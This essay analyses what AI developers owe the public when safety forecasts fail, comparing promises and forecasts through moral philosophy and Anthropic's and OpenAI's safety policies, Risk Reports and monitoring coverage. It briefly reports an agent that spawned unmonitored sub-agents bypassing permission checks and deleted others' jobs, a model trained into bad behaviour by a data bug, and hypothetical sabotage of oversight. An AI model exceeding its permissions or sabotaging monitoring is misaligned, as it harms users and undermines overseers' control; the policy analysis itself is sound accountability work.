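California once gave the public a similar power. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Anyone could then sue on the public's behalf, so Kasky didn't need to claim that he had lost anything because of the statements, and he didn't. The state's supreme court let the case go ahead in 2002, and Nike settled the following year. In 2004 voters approved Proposition 64, which limited such lawsuits to people who had lost money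 or property because of the practice they were suing over.

Someone who paid for a chatbot because its developer had lied about its safety might still have a claim under that law. Someone who was exposed to the chatbot's risks but never used it would have no such claim, and would also lack a contract like the one that allowed the surgeons' patients to sue.

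## What is owed when a forecast fails and no commitment was broken

When a developer's forecast fails, most of the people a model puts at risk have no legal claim, but the developer may still owe them something. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote in the foreword to the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". It is less obvious why a company owes this, and what the accounting should contain when a forecast has failed but the company has kept every commitment.

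### Expectations and assurances

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to work this out in chapter 7 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks breaking a promise is one case of a more general wrong, which concerns what people owe to others whom they have led to expect something. One common view instead holds that promises bind people because societies have a practice of promising, which promise-breakers abuse. To find the right principles, Scanlon asks which ones nobody could reasonably reject, given the burdens they would place on some people and how they would protect others.

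Suppose a woman mentions that she will be driving to the city on Friday, and can see that her neighbour is about to count on a lift instead of buying a train ticket. Under Scanlon's principle of due care, she shouldn't say this carelessly if she has good reason to think he would lose something significant by relying on it. If she led him to expect the drive, on purpose or through negligence, Scanlon's principle of loss prevention requires her to take reasonable steps to keep him from losing by it. She doesn't have to drive. She can tell him on Wednesday that she isn't going, while tickets are still cheap, or pay the difference if she tells him too late.

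The duty of fidelity is stricter. It arises when the neighbour wants to be sure of the lift, the woman knows this and sets out to assure him, and both understand what she is doing. She must then drive on Friday unless he releases her or she has a special justification, such as an emergency. Warning him that she won't drive is no longer enough. Scanlon argues that people have good reason to want to be able to count on something, which is worth more to them than a warning or compensation.

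A developer that publishes a forecast without assuring anyone that it will come true is in the same position as the woman who only mentioned her plans. It owes its readers care in making the forecast and a warning if the forecast is going to fail, but it doesn't have to make the forecast come true.

Scanlon was writing about expectations of a person's own conduct, whereas a forecast that a filter will stop attackers is partly about the world. His reasoning still seems to apply. Readers can lose as much by relying on a developer's forecasts as by relying on its plans, and the developer is usually the first to see that a forecast is failing. A principle that the developer should share what it knows would be hard to reject, because doing so is usually a small burden.

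### Whether anyone relied on the forecast

The duty to prevent loss applies only when someone could lose by relying on a forecast, and some people do rely on safety plans. Mowshowitz wrote that many had relied on Anthropic's earlier policy in important decisions. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy bound it to pause on its own. The researchers who joined OpenAI's Superalignment team also had reason to rely on the announcement OpenAI used to recruit them.

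Lawmakers are probably the most important readers of these forecasts. A legislator who leaves a requirement out of a bill because developers seem to have the problem under control is relying on their forecasts, and millions of people may bear the loss if those forecasts are wrong. Anthropic publishes its Roadmap partly because it thinks policymakers and customers should know where safety practices are headed. This invites policymakers to take its forecasts into account, so if one fails, the company couldn't fairly say it had no reason to expect them to do so.

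A developer doesn't need to know exactly who relied on a forecast, because Scanlon's principles depend on what it has good reason to believe. But it matters how confident the forecast was. If a developer gave a safeguard a 60% chance of being ready, it also told readers there was a 40% chance it wouldn't be. It owes them news of the outcome, but they can't complain that it misled them just because the safeguard was late. They have a stronger complaint if the developer wrote that it was highly confident.

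### What "subject to change" cancels

Anthropic describes its Roadmap as "subject to change". For most of the goals, this rules out a duty of fidelity, because readers know the company has reserved the right to change them. It also weakens the claim of anyone who relied heavily on a single date. A legislator who dropped a bill because of one Roadmap target would have taken a risk Anthropic had pointed out.

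The phrase "subject to change" doesn't cancel the duty to warn. Passengers who see it on a railway timetable know that some trains won't run as planned. They still expect the company to announce when it cancels their train, because they can't learn of a particular cancellation from a general notice.

When Anthropic moved the target for its security prototype in May 2026, it also reported that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated computer networks would be feasible in the next one to two years. This gave a useful early warning to anyone counting on such networks. By October the company was planning to run models on isolated systems in the near future, so it had apparently become more optimistic. Because both judgements were dated, readers could compare them.

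OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. This is a harder case, because OpenAI had not committed to report on that expectation. Its duty to warn readers therefore depends entirely on having created the expectation. On 6 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical abilities in Astra, it owed readers a plain statement that the promised level of detail might come too late. Most of them seem to have learned from Axios, twelve days later, that the rewrite of the framework was unfinished. The delay was short, but it fell in the weeks when outsiders most needed to know which rules applied.

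### People who never read the plan

Most people have never read a safety plan, so no developer has led them to expect anything from one. Scanlon's principles about expectations don't directly help these people, although they bear much of the risk.

A better argument starts from the developer's own reliance on the forecast. A developer that keeps building more dangerous models needs a justification it could offer to the people it puts at risk. Often the justification is that a safeguard will be ready in time. If that forecast fails, so does the justification, whether or not anyone outside the company had read the forecast. This fits Scanlon's wider theory, in which the test of a person's conduct is whether it can be justified to everyone it affects.

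People who never read the plan would gain little from a web announcement they will not see. The developer owes them safer conduct, or a new justification that doesn't depend on the failed forecast.

A developer that had published nothing would owe the same people the same thing. Publication still matters because it lets outsiders see what the justification was and notice when it has lapsed.

### Promises as a transfer of authority

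David Owens would draw the line between forecasts and promises elsewhere. In *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), he denies that promises are mainly about expectations. He thinks people have an interest in authority, meaning they want to be entitled to decide whether someone else does a thing, and a promise gives them that entitlement. The promise binds even if the person who received it never believed it and would lose nothing if the promiser broke it.

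Suppose a company's executives spend a year reassuring worried people that a monitoring system will be ready, and always add that this is not a commitment. On Scanlon's account, they come close to having a duty of fidelity, because they know people want assurance and deliberately provide it. On Owens's account, the company has made no promise, however reassuring it was, because it refused to give the public any authority over the decision; it may still have misled people.

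The difference matters for the disputed column in Anthropic's policy that begins with "We will". Scanlon would ask what assurance Anthropic meant to give and what readers could reasonably take from it. For Owens, the company's statement that its Roadmap goals are "not hard commitments" would mostly settle the question. Scanlon's approach seems better suited to documents like this one, because a company shouldn't be able to reassure people in a table and withdraw the reassurance in an introduction.

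In "Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism" (2008), Seana Shiffrin also treats a promise as a transfer of a right to decide. She argues that people need the power to make such transfers in order to have relationships on morally equal terms, partly because one person is often more vulnerable than the other. She had friends and partners in mind, but the public is far more vulnerable to an AI developer than the other way around.

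If Scanlon is right, a developer that forecasts carefully and always warns people in time may have met its duties to its readers. Shiffrin's argument suggests that something could still be missing, because the public would still depend on decisions it has no say in. That dependence gives people a reason to demand a promise where a warning would come too late to help them, though it doesn't turn forecasts into promises.

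### Five duties after a miss

A developer whose forecast fails can owe up to five things:

1. **Announce the miss.** This applies to any published forecast that readers might have acted on. If the developer can see the miss coming, it should not wait for the deadline.
2. **Explain the cause.** Readers need to know whether to distrust the developer's other forecasts. If staff moved to more urgent work, the other dates may still be sound, but if the research proved much harder than expected, similar projects may be late too.
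3. **Identify what relied on the forecast.** Outsiders often can't tell which other safeguards or risk ratings assumed that it would come true.
4. **Issue a new forecast with a probability.** This applies for as long as the goal still matters. Without a new forecast, readers have only an old expectation that they know to be wrong.
5. **Change conduct.** This applies only where safety depended on the forecast. The developer might delay a model, restrict its use or put another safeguard in place.

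A developer that announces and explains a missed forecast helps readers stop relying on it before it does them more harm. Giving them a new probability is part of taking due care over what they expect next. But the developer owes a change in conduct to everyone it exposes to the risk, not just to its readers.

Anthropic met the first three duties when it corrected a risk rating in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company raised its rating for February from very low to low. Anthropic explained that its February report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback to its models. It also warned that the discovery made it more likely that other gaps existed that it didn't know about. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, roughly 50,000 people had used the unfiltered platforms. Correcting a past assessment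 went beyond what a failed forecast would have required, but it shows that a company can publish this sort of explanation.

### Whether developers would forecast less

Developers can avoid most of these duties by publishing fewer forecasts, or by making them too vague to fail. Anthropic shows signs of this. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it listed four ways in which it had fallen short, including running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It concluded that it should track compliance better and build more flexibility into its policies. More flexibility may well have been sensible, but it also makes misses rarer without improving safety.

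In May 2026, Anthropic decided not to set another dated goal for data retention because it thought internal processes would push the work forward well enough. That may be true, but outsiders lost a deadline they could check.

Most of the duties take little effort, which weakens the objection. Anthropic's explanation of the alignment goal it retired in October is about 200 words long. The demanding duty is to change conduct, and a developer can't escape it by keeping its forecast private, because the duty comes from exposing people to a risk. But a private forecast makes a breach much harder to notice, so a company may still gain by saying less.

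Outsiders can reduce that gain. If critics attack every miss that a developer admits and ignore companies that publish no forecasts, they will make the objection true. Mowshowitz responded better in his review of Anthropic's August Risk Report. He had doubted that such reports would be worthwhile, but changed his mind because this one disclosed embarrassing failures that Anthropic could have kept to itself. He then criticised the failures at length.

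A company that expected to pay damages whenever an honest forecast failed would have a strong reason to publish nothing. That is a good argument for treating the duties that follow a failed forecast as moral ones, and reserving legal penalties for careless or dishonest forecasts.

### Anthropic's retired alignment goal

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic retired a Roadmap goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", 18 days after its target date. The company had not committed to reaching the goal and had achieved a good part of it, so the case is a realistic test of the five duties.

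Anthropic kept its constitution current and assessed its models, but it did less red-teaming of its arguments for their alignment than it had intended. It also stopped its routine checks of training data because they had found nothing its other reviews missed. It had planned to describe those checks in its Risk Reports and later extend them to internal models used for high-stakes work.

The table compares Anthropic's October update with the five duties.

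| Duty | What Anthropic did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the miss | Published what it had done less of and what it had stopped, but labelled the goal "Retired" | Mostly met |
| Explain the cause | Gave a reason for stopping the data checks, but none for the reduced red-teaming | Partly met |
| Identify what relied on it | Did not discuss this in the update | Not met |
| Issue a new forecast | Planned to publish more of its thinking, with no date or probability | Not met |
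| Change conduct | Announced no change in response | Unclear whether it owed one |

The label matters because someone counting misses from the status lines in Anthropic's archive would find none. They would have to read the update to learn that part of the work fell short.

Anthropic's reason for stopping the data checks is plausible but incomplete. A check may find nothing because the data are clean or because it can't detect the faults that are there. The August Risk Report described at least one serious fault in training data. As Mowshowitz recounts, a bug in one dataset taught a model to engage in bad behaviour that it was only supposed to learn to report. Anthropic found the problem and restarted training from an earlier point. It could run its constitution check on that dataset and publish the result. If the check caught the bug, the decision to stop would be much easier to accept.

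The missing explanation for the reduced red-teaming is more important. Anthropic could catch up later if staff were busy with something more urgent, but if nobody knew how to red-team such arguments thoroughly, the problem would probably get worse as models improved. Anthropic had also committed to trying not to weaken goals simply because it couldn't achieve them, and readers can't judge whether it did that here unless they know why it did less red-teaming.

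Other parts of Anthropic's plan depend on this work. The Roadmap still lists "systematic alignment audits and other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution" among what the company expects to have in place when its models can automate research. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argued that severe and widespread hidden misalignment was unlikely, based partly on its alignment assessment. Less red-teaming weakens that argument, and Anthropic hasn't estimated by how much.

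Very little replaced the goal. Anthropic plans, at a minimum, to keep publishing the latest constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on it. Until July, the 90 days began when Anthropic updated the constitution internally. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and it makes some sense to publish the text that models in use were trained on. But if the first relevant deployment, inside or outside the company, comes six months after the update, the public could now wait about nine months for the new text instead of three.

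Alignment is now the only one of the Roadmap's four areas without its own dated goal. The monitoring goal partly covers alignment, since one of its purposes is to check that models adhere to the constitution.

In November Anthropic delayed pretraining, partly to improve alignment, and Eadicicco reported that the company paused general releases. A developer might owe this kind of change in conduct after missing an alignment goal, but there is no evidence that the retired goal prompted either change.

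### The rule on reporting missed goals

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic has committed to addressing in each Risk Report any changes to its Roadmap and "any cases where we failed to meet our goals". This covers the alignment goal whether Anthropic calls it missed or retired, because retiring a goal changes the Roadmap. Each report must also cover noteworthy changes in safety practices since the previous report and explain how they affect the overall risk. If the August report presented the data checks as a continuing practice, Anthropic must explain why it stopped them and how that affected the risk.

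No Risk Report seems to have done this by 5 December 2026. The August report covers the period up to 15 July, three months before Anthropic retired the goal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October, the day after the retirement, but it concerned the August report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though the reviewers reported no redactions and no changes to their conclusions.

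Anthropic still has until about 14 February 2027 to publish its next report. The policy allows at most 30 days between the date a report covers and its publication, so the August report should have come out by 14 August, and the next is due within six months of that date.

Anthropic did not break a commitment by missing its alignment goal, but it will if it leaves the goal out of the next report. A report that only repeated the October update would probably satisfy that commitment, but readers would still not know why red-teaming was reduced or have a date for the next alignment goal.

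### Automated research before the monitoring is ready

The stakes would be higher if Anthropic missed its goal for monitoring its internal AI development. Suppose that on 15 February 2027 the company determines that one of its internal models can replace its researchers, and the monitoring system it had aimed to finish by 1 January is still incomplete. If the items in its policy are only public goals and neither of its duties to delay applies, Anthropic would have broken no commitment.

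This is possible but far from certain. Anthropic's best model scored 62.8% in August on the company's test of whether models could substitute for its researchers, and the company thinks 85% would represent full substitution. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, so the company couldn't easily claim to be surprised if they did.

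But one of Anthropic's published forecasts would have failed. Anthropic expects to accomplish most of its Roadmap goals by the time the capability arrives, and it lists the monitoring among them. Someone who looked only at the word "most" could still count the forecast as a success, so Anthropic would have to name the monitoring to announce the miss honestly.

If the new model's risks significantly exceeded those Anthropic had already analysed in public, its policy would require it to publish an analysis of them within 30 days, by 17 March. Its rule on missed goals could allow a longer delay. If its next Risk Report came out on 30 January and covered events up to 31 December, it could leave out a goal missed on 1 January, and the following report might not come until the end of July. Anthropic could post an update on its Roadmap page much sooner, but it has set no deadline for doing so. The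 duty to announce the miss would therefore go further than Anthropic's rules. The company should report by 1 January that the system is late, because by then it would certainly know.

It would also have to explain which safety arguments relied on the monitoring. In Mowshowitz's summary of one argument from August, a model that tried to cause a catastrophe would have to think about it so much that the company would catch it at least once. That argument can be no stronger than the monitoring it relies on. In August one of the company's monitors examined a 25% sample of potentially high-impact actions by the most common coding agents, and the company sampled only 0.2% of some other internal traffic.

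In one incident, an employee whose use of AI wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without monitoring or the usual permission checks. Staff found out after the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. A similar gap would be much more dangerous with a model that could do the work of the whole research staff.

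Anthropic would then owe a new forecast, perhaps a 70% chance of finishing the system by April and 90% by July. It would also owe a change in conduct, because it had planned to have the monitoring in place before taking on this risk. At a minimum, it should restrict the new model to systems that the existing monitoring covers fully. The company has already done something similar, when it began using its most capable internal model of 2026 only in places with better controls.

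Anthropic could object that if it stops while its rivals continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That is a serious argument against a long unilateral pause, but a much weaker one against restricting where one model runs, which would slow some research and let the rest continue. If the company couldn't restrict the model without stopping most of its work, it would have to give the public a new reason for going ahead. Pointing out that it never committed to finish the monitoring would answer the charge of a broken promise, but it wouldn't make the risk acceptable to the people exposed to it. Anthropic writes in its policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover, and this would clearly be such a case.

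### When no one asks

Companies have little outside reason to meet these duties if nobody follows up. The best evidence comes from corporate targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which resemble Roadmap goals because companies publish them with a date and usually face no penalty for missing them. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) covers 1,041 companies with targets for 2020.

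They found that 88 companies missed their targets, or 12% of the 721 companies with a known outcome. Another 320 companies stopped reporting on their targets, leaving the outcomes unclear. If all 320 had also missed, the miss rate for the whole group would be 39%.

A company could benefit from announcing a target and lose almost nothing if it missed. Announcing the targets brought companies more favourable media coverage and better environmental ratings. Jiang, Kim and Lu found no significant reaction in share prices, media coverage or environmental ratings when companies missed them, and no significant change in the number of shareholder proposals on environmental issues.

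With only 88 known misses, the study might not have detected small reactions. The pandemic also cut many companies' emissions in 2020, which probably made targets easier to meet. AI developers have a smaller and more attentive audience, including people who read their policies line by line. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that fear of criticism is what stops companies from publishing clear targets, since most of those that missed seem to have faced very little criticism.

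None of the goals in Anthropic's public archive has disappeared in this way. Each has an update, including the retired one. OpenAI's aim of solving the core problems of alignment by July 2027 is at much greater risk of disappearing. The team behind it no longer exists, and OpenAI didn't undertake to report the outcome, so someone will probably have to ask for it that month. If OpenAI misses that date, it will owe the public an acknowledgement, an explanation and a new estimate. If it has been building more capable models on the assumption that the problem would be solved in time, it will also owe the public a slower pace of development.

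## Choosing whether to promise or to predict

In its safety plan, a developer can promise a safeguard, predict that it will be in place, or set it as a public goal. This choice largely determines what the developer owes after a failure. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced an implied duty to pause with public goals, Risk Reports and a few commitments that depend on its competitors' conduct. Its reasons and its critics' objections matter to any developer drafting a plan.

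### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to holding back any model capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards made the risk acceptable, with an exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund explain that in 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy broadened it, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

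Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) starts with more modest safeguards than the old policy did, and the company adds stronger ones if its competitors have them or if it has a clear lead. The old policy started with strong future safeguards, which the company could weaken if its competitors' safeguards were weaker.

The modest set includes all the safeguards Anthropic already had. But Anthropic turned its own commitment to protect its models from theft by hostile states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped a commitment to prepare a full case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

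Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might leave the least careful developers in the lead. When it announced the change, it also said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to build the later safeguards. It had never defined most of those safeguards. It could have defined them loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought that would defeat the policy's purpose.

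### Karnofsky's case

Holden Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, and he defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues mainly that a rigid commitment helps only if the people who write it can foresee which action will be right, because a wrong guess commits the company to the wrong action.

Karnofsky thinks this happened with the duty to pause. In 2023 he had imagined that models would cross a fairly clear line into danger, early enough for companies to hold back but late enough for governments to take the danger seriously. Instead, there has been a long period in which companies can neither show that their models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of how much its models help with biological weapons, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky expects that a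 company that paused during this period would look alarmist, while its competitors would find it easier to recruit and raise money.

A commitment can also misdirect effort. Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the old security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard without its main new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. He considers the limit a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have made it safer overall.

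The next set of safeguards seemed out of reach. Karnofsky saw two options: gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He compares this to a runner who is faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record. In his view, a public goal affects what a company does because its leaders have openly backed the goal, so anyone who endangers it meets resistance and may get a worse performance review.

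Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it needed the exception. Karnofsky thought this was reasonable but leaned against it. Staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and other developers might have learned that a company can drop a commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

Karnofsky's best evidence that achievable goals work is the filters against chemical and biological misuse, which he says are strong because of the old policy. But Anthropic built those filters while it still had a duty to hold models back. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure to build them came from having a public goal that leaders supported. He may be right, but the filters can't show how well a goal works without that duty, and he accepts that this is an open question.

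### The critics' case

Karnofsky conceded that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself so that it could not change course later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him so more than a dozen times. He had been asking them about what he saw as a broken promise not to advance the state of AI. They disputed that promise but, by his account, told him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it.

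This is one person's memory of private conversations, but it fits Karnofsky's concession and the wording of the old policy, which was presented as a public commitment. Mowshowitz reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments and that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said that he had never relied on the policy. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post was willing to believe him but wanted to see a prediction written in advance before giving him credit as a forecaster, which is a fair standard for both critics and companies.

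Mowshowitz also criticised the new policy itself. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, and it would presumably judge its own argument. He thinks a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that its argument is strong enough. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to build particular safeguards or admit that it hadn't. He also worries that a company with no duty to pause will stop maintaining the ability to pause.

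Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred Anthropic to abandon the promise openly rather than ignore it or escape it by arguing that its own models added little to the danger. Their main remaining concern was that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

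They also suggested commitments that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its competitors did. It could have guaranteed a minimum staff or budget for its Roadmap goals, or required its board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level. These suggestions are a strong reply to Karnofsky, because Anthropic controls its own budget and approval process, and neither commitment is likely to force it into a serious mistake. He has a good argument against a duty to pause for years, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced that duty with so few smaller ones.

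### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute comes down to how often a pause would be right and whether the company would pause without a commitment. Take all the situations in which a commitment would require a pause. Let p be the share in which pausing is right, and r the share of those in which the company would pause anyway. Let B be the benefit of a right pause and C the cost of a wrong one. If the company would never pause wrongly by choice, and always keeps its commitments, the commitment is worth making when

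p(1 − r)B > (1 − p)C.

Suppose the company would choose to pause in only 10% of the cases where it should. If the benefit of a right pause equals the harm of a wrong one, the commitment is worth making only if pausing is right more than 53% of the time. If the benefit is five times the harm, that threshold falls to 18%. It rises from 18% to 29% if the company would choose to pause in half of the cases where it should.

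Karnofsky's argument implies a low p, because he thinks a lone pause would usually fail while competitors carried on. He also trusts Anthropic's judgement more than its critics do, which implies a higher r. The critics expect commercial pressure to be greatest when a pause is most needed, so they would put r close to zero. They also think the benefit of a right pause could be enormous. Neither side has published figures, so nobody can say which side the formula supports.

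The formula leaves out two effects. Anthropic could rewrite its old commitment, and eventually did, which made the commitment less valuable than one it couldn't change. But a duty to pause also encourages a company to finish its safeguards early, which can help even if the company never has to pause.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Besides the two situations in which Anthropic must delay a model that could automate AI research, version 3.0 has a third commitment about competitors. If strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay any model while it tries. Williams and Freund welcomed this commitment as a way for companies to push one another's standards up.

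Such commitments address Anthropic's concern about falling behind, because they require a delay only when the company is ahead or its competitors are careful too. Their weakness is that they require Anthropic to act only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies. AI developers keep much of their internal work secret, so Anthropic will often lack that evidence and have no duty to delay.

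The duty to match careful competitors is especially fragile because it applies only if all of them are careful. Suppose four competitors have highly capable models, and each independently has a 70% chance of being able to make a strong argument for safety. The chance that all four can is only 24%. The duty may therefore lapse because of one careless company, even if the other three have better safeguards than Anthropic.

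Karnofsky describes these commitments as a signal of intentions and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small. He opposed a stricter version that would require Anthropic to pause unless it had evidence about its competitors' safeguards, because the company might have to make a very costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

A third party could supply the evidence. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that a White House accord encourages similar steps across the industry. An evaluator with access to several companies could tell Anthropic whether the conditions for a delay applied, without revealing how any competitor's safeguards work. The companies would have to agree to this arrangement in advance and accept the evaluator's answer.

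### What has happened since

Anthropic's record since February 2026 gives some support to Karnofsky's argument that goals can motivate a company without a threat to stop development. The company met its red-teaming goal almost three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also reports that work on one of its security goals, which included building a way to verify which model produced an output, led the company to sign all the output its models produce internally. This has already caught one rare, harmless fault. However, Anthropic retired its alignment goal, and two of the harder goals aren't due until January.

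He also expected franker risk assessments once an unwelcome finding no longer forced the company to stop. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing gap in its filters and raised an earlier risk rating, which fits his expectation. But Anthropic had also admitted failures under the old policy. A better test will come when a model is close to the threshold for automated research.

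In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei might extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic was therefore willing to pause at least briefly without a duty to do so, which Mowshowitz had feared it might not even consider. But six weeks is far shorter than the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might have required, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

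Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. This is weak evidence against Karnofsky's view that a company that slowed down alone would mainly help its competitors, because it reflects only one day's trading and Karnofsky had a much bigger step in mind. Nolan also described growing criticism of Anthropic from AI safety advocates who were once its closest allies. Version 3.0 may have contributed to this criticism, but so may many other decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), responding to Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

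Karnofsky also expected that no leading developer would slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI was a partial exception in August. Its framework was one reason it restricted work on Astra, but the slowdown lasted only weeks.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges by July, but it isn't clear how much Anthropic influenced them. OpenAI introduced its own exception for when competitors are careless in April 2025, ten months before version 3.0.

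Nothing so far has tested the main question, which is what Anthropic will do if it has a model it considers highly dangerous and its competitors have one too.

### Which form fits which statement

A developer should commit to what it controls and can specify, and forecast what it doesn't control. When another part of the plan relies on a forecast, the developer should also commit to what it will do if the forecast is wrong. The examples in this table are illustrations, not quotations from any company's plan.

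| Subject of the statement | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An act that the company controls and can describe now | Commitment | Our board will vote before we deploy any model above this threshold. |
| A result that also depends on attackers, competitors or unsolved research | Forecast | There is a 75% chance that no outsider will find a general way around our filters in 2027. |
| Useful work that may need to change direction | Public goal, with commitments to staff it and report on it | We aim to finish this prototype by June. At least ten people will work on it, and we will publish the outcome. |
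| A result that another part of the plan needs | Forecast, with a commitment in case it fails | There is an 80% chance that our monitoring will be ready by March. Until it is, we will not let this model work unsupervised. |

To commit to an act, a company must be able to specify the right act as well as control whether it happens. Anthropic can pause whenever it likes, but Karnofsky had little confidence that anyone could describe in advance when it should. A company in that position could instead commit to a procedure, such as having its board consider a pause within a week of a serious monitoring failure or certain other events, and publish its reasons either way. Karnofsky has a private document on when he thinks a pause would be right. Publishing it would help outsiders judge the board's reasons, even if Anthropic didn't adopt it as a rule.

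Companies also need a way to change commitments without making them meaningless. Mowshowitz put "commitment" in quotation marks because Anthropic can revise its policy, and he offered to stop if the company made clear which commitments it could change only through a slower, clearly defined procedure. Karnofsky objects that revising the policy was already slow. If so, a fixed notice period would be a small burden on Anthropic. It could promise to publish any weaker version 60 days before it takes effect, instead of on the same day, as its rules now allow. Critics would have time to respond, and the company couldn't drop a commitment in the week it became inconvenient. An emergency exception might be necessary, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust should both have to approve its use.

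### Rewriting one sentence

Version 3.0 has a section on AI systems that could sabotage the work of the company using them. There, Anthropic writes, "We expect to continually be able to meet the criteria in the right column". The criteria are that a developer should make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The sentence was still in the policy in July. It is a forecast, and the company relies on it whenever it gives a model access to sensitive systems, but it has no end date, probability or independent judge. A drafter could repair it in six steps:

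1. **State the claim in full.** "We expect to be able to make a strong argument that our models will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely."
2. **Add a date.** "We expect to make this argument in every Risk Report we publish in 2027."
3. **Add a probability.** "We think there is an 85% chance that we will succeed in all of them."
4. **Add a resolution criterion.** "The forecast fails if any of these reports lacks the argument, or if reviewers with access to the full report conclude that the argument does not show the risk to be low."
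5. **Name the judge.** "Two outside reviewers will decide, and a third will settle any disagreement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will approve all three, and we will publish their names by 31 January 2027."
6. **State the action.** "If the forecast fails, then within seven days we will stop the models concerned from changing training code, safety tests or monitoring systems unless a person approves each change. This restriction will last until the reviewers accept a new argument."

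The figures are only examples, but working through them can reveal hidden assumptions. Anthropic publishes two to four Risk Reports a year. If the results are independent, an 85% chance that every report succeeds requires about a 92% chance for each of two reports, or 96% for each of four. Staff who are less confident than that about a single report should lower the overall figure.

The first five steps produce a forecast that outsiders can score. The sixth adds a commitment that Anthropic can keep even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Much of what these steps require is already in place, since the policy has a procedure for outside reviews and the Trust approves the reviewers.

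Karnofsky might object that this brings back the old pressure on risk assessments, since an unwelcome conclusion would again have consequences for the company. Those consequences would be much milder, however, because the company could keep developing and selling its models, and people outside it would make the decision. He has also warned that outside reviewers could be unreasonable, and that Anthropic would find it hard to answer them in public without revealing secrets. Suitable reviewers are also scarce, because many people in the field have social ties to Anthropic's staff or might receive donations from them. The third reviewer would help guard against unreasonable judgments, and an early deadline for naming all three would give the company time to find suitable people.

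### How each form goes wrong

A commitment loses most of its value if its exceptions apply when the company would most want to break it. Anthropic's old exception applied when a competitor moved ahead without equivalent safeguards, which is also when a pause would have lost it the most business. Such an exception may still be necessary, but using it should be uncomfortable. Karnofsky's original proposal with METR, the research group that helped develop these policies, would have required a company in that position to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Later versions should have kept that requirement.

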